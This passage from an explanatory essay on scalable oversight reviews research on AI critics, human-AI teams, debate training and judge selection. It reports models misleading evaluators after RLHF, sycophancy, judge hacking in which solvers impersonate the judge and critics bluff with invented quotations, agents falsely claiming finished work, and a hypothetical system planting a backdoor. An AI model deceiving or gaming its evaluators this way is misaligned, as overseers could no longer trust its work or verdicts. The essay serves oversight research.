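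Critics also say that one indivisible part is enough to defeat the method, since every question in a tree leads to many others. That follows if amplification has to handle every question by itself, but developers who could recognise indivisible questions could answer them another way or decline to rely on the answer. With the settings that worked best, Ought's experiment failed mostly by rejecting true claims, which is the safer kind of failure. A method that reliably failed this way would be useful even if it could settle only some questions, but the results changed sharply under other settings, so nobody can count on it yet.

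## Whether assistance makes people better evaluators

Ought's film-review judges overlooked missing evidence because each saw only a small part of the text. In recursive reward modelling, the person instead has an assistant that can read all of it and report what matters. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluation is usually easier than production and that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough from their feedback. The scheme also requires that people evaluate better with an assistant than without one, which they leave implicit.

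Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Nobody would have time to read every novel, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is much easier than writing a novel. But the person has to assign an assistant to every aspect that matters. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, the agent can end its novels in any way without lowering its score. They suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

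### Is checking easier than doing?

The essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's strategy, argues in detail that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can compare phones they could never build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend a total of 12 hours on it, three hours each. Even so, review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

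That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees may also agree because they share tastes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

The essay also gives counterexamples. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Dietary supplements often lack the benefits their makers claim, because customers have no laboratory to test them in. The examples closest to oversight involve a system trying to deceive its evaluator. Such a system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers fear that a program might escape from its test environment, they can't run it to see what it does, and rewriting it from scratch might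 be easier than finding the hidden flaw. The assumption is therefore more plausible for honest work than for deceptive work, where oversight matters most.

### How a mistake passes to the next cycle

Leike and colleagues also describe an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, with another agent to review them. A mistake in training the reviewer could spread like this:

1. People grade the reviewing agent. They reward it for finding wrong sums and unclear writing, but don't notice that it never asks how many analyses the researchers tried before choosing one to report.
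2. The reviewing agent therefore never learns to ask.
3. People use its reviews to grade the agent that writes papers. A paper that reports the best of twenty analyses looks stronger than an honest one. The review raises no objection, so people give the paper a high mark.
4. The writing agent learns to produce papers like this.
5. It then helps people to grade a third agent, which designs medical trials, and its reports treat choosing the best of twenty analyses as normal practice.

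By the last step, people would have to question something their assistant presents as standard. They are less likely to do so than the people in the first step, who only had to notice a missing question.

Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether such mistakes accumulate or die out. In a simple model, the answer depends on *g*, the average number of mistakes that each inherited mistake leads to in the next cycle. Suppose each cycle also introduces new mistakes into 2% of verdicts. If people and assistants catch half of the inherited mistakes, *g* is 0.5 and the share of wrong verdicts levels off at 2% / (1 − 0.5), or 4%. If *g* is 1.2, the share reaches about 15% in the fifth cycle and keeps growing.

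Leike and colleagues think that if developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue that every agent in the series is aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction. Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants and training agents to look for each other's mistakes. This would work well against random errors, but it would help less in the example above if all the assistants had learned from the same people, who had all overlooked the same question. The experiments below measure how much assistance helps within a single cycle, so they don't provide a value for *g*.

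### Critics that point out flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an early test in which people listed the flaws in an answer and could use criticisms written by a model. With this help they found about 50% more flaws, according to the essay on OpenAI's strategy, and took only slightly longer. They edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. The number of serious flaws they found rose, but the number of minor ones rose more. The type of flaw with the largest gain was omissions, which is encouraging because Ought's judges had been bad at noticing them.

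People with assistance also gave the answers lower marks. A longer list of flaws and a lower mark are improvements only if the flaws are real and important. The critic was also trained on criticisms written by the same pool of people, so it may have missed some of the same flaws they did.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained language models at OpenAI as critics to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, the critics' reviews were preferred to human reviews in 63% of comparisons, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to look for them. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

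The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false alarms, so the people contributed mainly by removing these. This is useful in training, where a false alarm penalises a model for correct code, but it doesn't help with bugs that the critic misses.

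Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a tension between solving school mathematics problems correctly and writing solutions that others can follow. In its training method, a small model checks the solutions. A "helpful" model is trained to write correct solutions that the checker accepts, and a "sneaky" model is trained to write wrong solutions that the checker accepts. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful model's solutions, but they also got worse at recognising that the sneaky model's solutions were wrong.

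### Trusting too much and too little

A person with an assistant can fail by accepting its mistakes (over-reliance) or by rejecting its correct verdicts (under-reliance). Suppose an assistant classifies 100 programs as working or broken and gets 80 right, and a person makes the final decision:

| | Person accepts the verdict | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (80) | 72 correct decisions | 8 mistakes from under-reliance |
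| Assistant wrong (20) | 14 mistakes from over-reliance | 6 correct decisions |

The final decisions are right 78 times, two fewer than if the person had accepted everything, because overriding the assistant corrected six mistakes and introduced eight.

Let *a* be the share of verdicts the assistant gets right, and let *u* and *c* be the shares of right and wrong verdicts, respectively, that the person overrides. Together, the person and the assistant are right *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of the time. This is better than the assistant alone only if *c*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). In the table, *c* is 30% and *u* is 10%, so the person is three times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the person would have to be more than four times as likely to do so to improve on the assistant alone.

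When an assistant is right 95% of the time, a person improves on it only if the share of its mistakes they catch is more than 19 times the share of its correct verdicts they override. Someone who overrides 5% of its correct verdicts would have to catch more than 95% of its mistakes. As assistants get better, people therefore need to be much more discerning to improve overall accuracy.

### When a team does worse than its better member

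Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

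The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

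The AI made 27 mistakes for every 100 bird pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

This is bad news for scalable oversight, which deals with tasks where the AI is better than the people supervising it. Evaluation is also a decision task, because the evaluator chooses between verdicts, and on decision tasks teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, teams did better than their better member by 0.19, but this wasn't significantly different from zero. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

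However, these averages don't show that developers should leave evaluation to the AI whenever it scores higher. Developers can calculate that score only on questions with known answers, and a system might be accurate on those but misleading about its own safety. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the few mistakes that would do serious harm.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Giving people and AI different parts of a task was associated with better results. These figures are provisional, since the researchers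 checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 analysis was too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. When people received explanations but no such feedback, teams fell short of their better member by 0.31. When people received both, teams outperformed their better member by 0.3, but the margin of error included zero. No study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Overseers of advanced systems would also have to learn from questions with known answers and hope that the lessons applied to questions without them.

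### Showing evidence without a verdict

In a 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two ways to combine people and AI. In rater assistance, an AI helps a person judge a case. In hybridization, people and AI judge separately, and developers decide which verdict to use for each case.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters had to classify each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict, repeating this process 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict.

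People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority vote of several people. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. People's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Using people's verdicts on them and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

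The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. The most useful help consisted of search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict:

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
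| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

People who saw the reasoning and verdict agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because it had still found useful passages but misread them. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best with quotations alone. Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate. They did not over-rely on the AI but were no more accurate than people without help. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and these raters had about twice as much to read as any other group.

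When a new round of raters used the quotations, their majority verdicts on the difficult sentences were right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Later, when raters had more experience, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters worse. Developers would therefore need to keep testing whether their assistance helps.

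Splitting the cases also limits how much people can achieve. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so nobody checked them. Even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. Because confidence meant agreement between repeated attempts, the AI would have seemed confident in any mistake it made consistently.

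### Reviewing work that is nearly all sound

Reviewers who see few mistakes face two further problems with attention. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists have known about this since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task modelled on airport luggage screening. Breaks may help with the first problem, but a well-rested reviewer can still suffer from the second.

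A reviewer may miss rare flaws even when weighing the evidence correctly. Suppose 80% of flawed programs look odd, and so do 10% of sound ones. If half of all programs are flawed, an odd-looking program is flawed 89% of the time, and the reviewer should reject it. If only one program in 100 is flawed, an odd-looking one is flawed 7% of the time. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should then approve everything, which would be right 99% of the time but catch no flaws. At that rate, rejecting odd-looking programs makes sense only if missing a flaw is more than about 12 times as bad as rejecting sound work.

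Developers should therefore tell reviewers how serious a missed flaw is, and measure their performance by the flaws they catch as well as their accuracy. They can also increase the share of flawed work that reviewers see. If an AI critic flags 90% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones, and people review only what it flags, the share of flawed programs they see rises from 1% to about 8%. However, nobody reviews the 10% of flawed programs that the critic misses. Developers can also plant known flaws among the real work. This keeps reviewers in practice and shows how many flaws they miss, but it takes up their time and may teach them to look only for the kind of flaw that developers plant.

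The psychological experiments used simple displays and images, so they don't show how large these effects would be for someone reading programs or long arguments. UK AISI lists this as a problem for future research. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews reports that something similar already happens to people who use AI agents. After many permission requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

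Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could also affect training. If developers treat an approval as positive feedback, a click from someone who didn't read the request counts as much as a careful judgement. Recursive reward modelling could then pass that mistake on to the next cycle.

### Which kinds of help find errors

Where help improved detection, it gave people something specific to check, such as a possible flaw in an answer or a quotation about a disputed fact. Verdicts with reasoning mostly made people agree with the AI. Few of these studies report how confident people were, but in Recchia and colleagues' experiment on difficult questions, people became more confident even in the AI's wrong answers.

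A person can correctly reject a solution without finding the error in it. Suppose someone finds the real mistake in 40% of flawed solutions and guesses on the rest. They will reject 70% of the flawed solutions, but in nearly half of those cases they won't know what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check whether a person has found the real error. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts marked the errors. One set contains arguments that are right that a program is broken but wrong about what the bug is.

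They used the collection to test language models, and some were much better than others at identifying the actual error. The same test with human raters would show whether a critic had helped them understand a flaw or only made them more willing to reject the answer.

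## Training systems against a fallible judge

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe how well people judge answers that were not optimised to win their approval. The oversight proposals train systems on people's verdicts, which makes the systems produce more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that the judge fails to catch. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary answers but badly on answers from a system trained on that judge's verdicts.

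### A judge who catches nine wrong answers in ten

Suppose a judge approves every right answer and catches 90% of the wrong ones. On easy tasks, a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 2 of the 82 answers the judge approves are wrong. On hard tasks, the system gives 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The judge still catches 90% of the wrong answers, but 9 of the 19 it approves are wrong.

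If a share *w* of the answers is wrong and the judge misses a share *m* of those, then a share *wm* / (*wm* + 1 − *w*) of the approved answers is wrong. Even if *m* is small, this share approaches 1 as *w* approaches 1. A judge's catch rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far developers can trust an approval on hard ones.

So far the system has stayed the same. What training does to it depends on why the judge misses one wrong answer in ten. If the misses are random, being right still pays best, as in the holiday debates. But suppose the judge always misses one kind of mistake, such as a proof that quietly assumes its own conclusion. Wrong answers of this kind earn as much as right ones. If training removes every answer the judge rejects and keeps the approved ones in their original proportion of 10 to 9, the hard tasks change like this:

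| Out of 100 answers to hard tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 53 |
| Wrong, and the judge catches it | 81 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the judge misses it | 9 | 47 |
| Share of wrong answers the judge catches | 90% | 0% |

The system has improved a great deal, but the judge now catches none of its mistakes. Developers see a 100% approval rate, and if they retest the judge on the old answers, they will still measure a 90% catch rate.

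The proportion need not stay at 10 to 9, either. Solving a hard problem takes ability that the system may lack, while a single trick may work on every problem. Since both earn the same reward, training may increasingly favour the trick. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. The system need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces the trick whether or not the system represents it as a trick.

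### Agreeable answers and convincing ones

The best-known example is sycophancy, a system's tendency to tell people what they already believe. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. In existing data on human preferences, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained to predict their judgements sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. A system trained on such judgements can therefore learn to cater to evaluators' confirmation bias.

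Sycophancy works only on a judge who already has an opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested questions on which evaluators mostly had no opinion beforehand. They used imperfect rewards to train models to answer questions about long texts and write programs, then had people with limited time check the results. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks.

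Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions about texts, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators chose "unsure". The researchers conclude that the first models learned to exploit human weaknesses because their reward was imperfect. The models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it separates the effect of a flawed reward from the effect of training itself.

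### Persuading people without being right

A more persuasive system has more ways to win a verdict it doesn't deserve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured AI systems' persuasiveness in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

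The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

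Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. Human debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, debaters with extra coaching did as well as the AI. This matters for oversight because a judge has the same limited time however many claims there are to check.

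In the experiment, 48% of people who first opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. AI can therefore change people's minds, which a debater has to do to correct a judge who starts out wrong or mislead one who starts out right. Stubbornness may protect judges less than the research on confirmation bias suggests. But the participants were not judging which answer was correct, and nobody argued the other side.

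In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each transcript without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the debates. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same marks for most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality.

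Better presentation won the model barely more than half its debates, which gives some reason to doubt that polish is enough to win over these raters. But nobody had trained this model against them. Training a debater on their verdicts could find the kinds of polish that do win, so a developer might still worry that the debater would simply become more polished.

### The mistakes that survive review

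*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. People would review the agents' work, and the agents' training would reward work that reviewers approve of. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one.
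2. On these tasks, approval doesn't reliably indicate that the work is correct.
3. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
4. The mistakes that remain are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make them harder still to spot.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises an agent's work for reviewers' approval more than human researchers optimise theirs. They add that agents may make mistakes no human researcher would make. An agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer could easily correct this, but might never think to look at the file name. Scientists usually correct such mistakes later, when other results don't fit. Safety researchers may not get that chance if developers have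 already deployed a dangerous system.

The argument describes the incentives persuasively but doesn't establish how large the effect is. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that cheat on impossible programming tasks or falsely claim to have finished them, but acknowledge that many such mistakes are still fairly easy to catch. These examples don't include mistakes that reviewers miss. To count those, researchers need tasks with known answers, which is why the experiments below mostly use mathematics and programming.

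### An opponent with a reason to object

Supporters of debate can reply that Bowkis and colleagues describe a reviewer working alone. In a debate, training rewards a second system for exposing mistakes the judge would otherwise miss. Training that makes one debater better at hiding flaws should also make its opponent better at finding them.

On the hard tasks described earlier, an answer with a hidden mistake earned as much reward as a right answer. If a critic now persuades the judge to reject 70% of the answers with hidden mistakes and, by inventing flaws, 10% of the right answers, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so training again favours right answers. But the critic earns the same reward for getting a right answer rejected as for exposing a wrong one. If it learns to get 70% of the right answers rejected too, the judge accepts both kinds equally often and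 the benefit disappears. Adding a critic therefore helps only if the judge still finds real flaws more convincing than invented ones after the critic has also been trained.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early positive result, after a previous attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain. Two copies of a model trained by debating each other, arguing for assigned answers to questions about stories, and a language model judged them. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win, while training a consultant with no opponent brought no such improvement. Because the debaters didn't choose their answers, the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a system choose right answers more often.

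### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticised it. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The judge was a smaller language model in the first set of runs and the same model as the debaters in the second.

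The proposer's solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training without a critic, but not as well as training on the true answers. The judge itself became much less accurate. After about 50 steps of training in the longer version, it began rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes the critic first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, though the increase was slower.

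The solutions improved even though the verdicts deteriorated, because training compares answers with each other and a right answer only has to do better than a wrong one. If the critic gets 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones rejected, a right answer is still four times as likely to be accepted. A developer who wants only better solutions might accept this, but one who relies on the verdicts to decide whether a system is safe could not.

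Wells and colleagues advise caution about the gains because each version was run only once and the team had put more work into the instructions for debate than into the baseline's. They think the critic's behaviour is the more important finding and attribute it to the rules. The critic got no reward for admitting that a solution was right, and it always spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether training would keep producing new tricks.

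### Less hacking with a critic than without one

The strongest evidence for the reply comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, it also read an objection from a critic, played by the same model as the solver. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

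Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. About 90% of its solutions included passages that impersonated the judge 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy rose more slowly but then held up. The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. In the worked example above, the coefficient would fall from 0.69 to 0. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

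| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

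However, this success depended on limiting the critic's objections to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary experiments without this limit, the objections became very long, the judge found length convincing, and the critic won almost every debate. The limit stopped this, but it also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, holding AI to human length and speed removed its advantage over the debaters.

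Telling the critic to be honest did not help. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against every solution. Training made them behave alike because the reward was the same. Overriding instructions in this way could also be beneficial. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

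They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and brought the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge. An extra turn of argument had made little difference in the experiments with untrained debaters, probably because those debaters had not learned to bluff.

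In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with access to the true answers. It learned to say whether a solution was correct when that was its task, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. A critic can evidently recognise a mistake and still fail to persuade the judge, so making critics more capable will not be enough if the judge can't follow them.

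### Does the critic need training?

If the supporters' reply is right, a critic that improves alongside its opponent should do better than one that stays the same. The evidence on this conflicts. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) imitated training by having models write many solutions and objections and favouring those that did best with a judge. The judges were again language models. On programming problems, favouring solutions in this way lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the critic's best objections brought no detectable further gain.

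Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary work that a critic kept fixed during training was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment could select only from answers the models had already produced, while real training can discover tricks that are new to a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions in its main analysis and says its results can't settle the matter. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the hacking by critics, since a critic that isn't rewarded for winning has no pressure to learn to bluff.

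### From model judges to people

All these experiments on training debaters used models as judges. People judged the answers in the work by Wen and colleagues and in the persuasion studies, but those systems had no trained opponent. The closest human evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, in the experiment that compared people with weaker models. People judged claims about little-known scientific developments, and a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single consultant made no significant difference. But the debaters had not been trained against any judge, and they defended fixed statements assigned by the researchers. For that reason, Carro and colleagues point out, the results show how judges do on average, not how they do against the most misleading claims a debater could choose.

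People might resist some of the tricks that worked on model judges. A person would probably notice if a system posed as the judge in its solution. But people have less patience for checking long calculations, and may be just as easily swayed by a confident objection. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on 631 debate speeches. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did, but tended to give lower scores. Human and model judges that agree on ordinary speeches may still have different blind spots, and training would favour outputs that exploit the blind spots of whichever judge it used.

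The tasks differ too. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a solver can show that a quotation the critic invented doesn't appear in the solution. But if a critic says that a safety experiment is irrelevant because its model was too small, experts may disagree about whether this is true. Bowkis and colleagues expect many of the questions at the end of a debate about safety to be like this. Combining several judges would help only if they didn't all make the same mistake, and proofs that allow for some judge error need a limit on how often it occurs. For disputed judgements like these, nobody has measured how often a trained critic could make people reject sound work, or how often a trained opponent could make them accept flawed work.

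## Selecting, training and combining judges

Most judges in these experiments worked alone and had little training. Developers could instead select unusually good judges, give judges more training, or have several decide together. Psychologists have tried all three approaches, but mostly on tasks where nobody was trying to fool the judge.

### Superforecasters and superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell base their hope for "superjudges" on an analogy with forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, such as a country leaving the eurozone. The researchers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. After each year they put the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

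Selection worked. The superforecasters stayed ahead in later years, and about 70% of them remained in the top 2% from one year to the next. Less than an hour of training on probability and common biases also improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, and that superforecasters became about 50% more accurate after joining a team of other superforecasters.

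The best forecasters stayed good, which matters because some people always do well by luck. Suppose 1,000 judges are each right 60% of the time, and each judges 20 debates. About 16 of them will get at least 17 right. A developer who hired those 16 because they seemed at least 85% accurate would find that they were on average right about 60% of the time on the next 20 debates. Finding superjudges therefore takes repeated tests on new questions.

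Those tests must also cover different subjects, because judging skill has to carry over to questions without known answers. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer. They also warn against simply hiring experts, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. None of the debate experiments above tested whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on another.

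Judging debates also differs from forecasting because a debater trained on a judge's verdicts adapts to the judge's mistakes, while elections and wars don't adapt to forecasters'. Candidate superjudges might judge ordinary debates more accurately than other people and still share a blind spot with them, which debaters would then find through training. To qualify, they would have to stay accurate when judging debaters trained on their own verdicts.

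*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, cites studies of legal judges as evidence that bias and inconsistency persist after extensive training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning among the biases that trained judges show. In one such study, from 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 US magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a plainly false claim that the case was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded an average of $1,249,000.

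However, legal judges rarely learn whether their verdicts were right, while the forecasters could see their scores. Debate judges who practise on questions with known answers would be more like the forecasters.

Irving and Askell would ideally pick judges without an answer key, for example by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. But on a question that most people get wrong, selecting for agreement removes the judges who got it right.

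### What training changes

In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested two short courses in avoiding bias, a computer game and a video. The experiments covered six biases in total, including confirmation bias and anchoring. The game, which gave players feedback on their own mistakes, reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced them by about 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problems that the training hadn't covered.

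Participants in a bias experiment may be on their guard, so Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge hid the test in a 2019 study of 290 graduate students. The students solved a business case in which a racing team has to decide whether to compete despite a series of engine failures. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the tempting choice is to race. Some students happened to have their debiasing training before the case and others after it, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose to race.

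This is good evidence that training can carry over to a task that doesn't look like a test. But it is only one case, and the order in which people were trained depended on the timetable, not random assignment. Hans Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only about a dozen studies that had properly measured whether such training lasts or transfers. They judged the evidence insufficient to say that the training helps much in real life.

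Argument mapping is closer to what a debate judge does. Students draw a diagram of an argument, with the conclusion at the top and each reason and objection attached to the claim it bears on. In 2018, Simon Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped passages of philosophy and received individual feedback every week. These students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than other students on the logical reasoning part of the US law school entrance test. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 76th percentile.

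Since the students practised on philosophy and the test used short everyday arguments, some of the skill must have transferred. However, the students had chosen the seminar, so they may have been more motivated than the comparison group. Twelve weeks of individual feedback is a lot to give thousands of raters, though it might be worthwhile for a small panel of superjudges.

An argument map could help with some of the failures in OpenAI's physics debates, where judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. It would not help with an obfuscated argument, because it would show every step and none would look wrong. Debiasing courses teach people to recognise biases in general, and nobody in them argues back. A dishonest debater could tell a trained judge that the other side's evidence only seems strong because of confirmation bias. Neither Morewedge's nor Sellier's experiments tested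 whether this training protects a judge from a skilled liar.

### Seven judges and a vote

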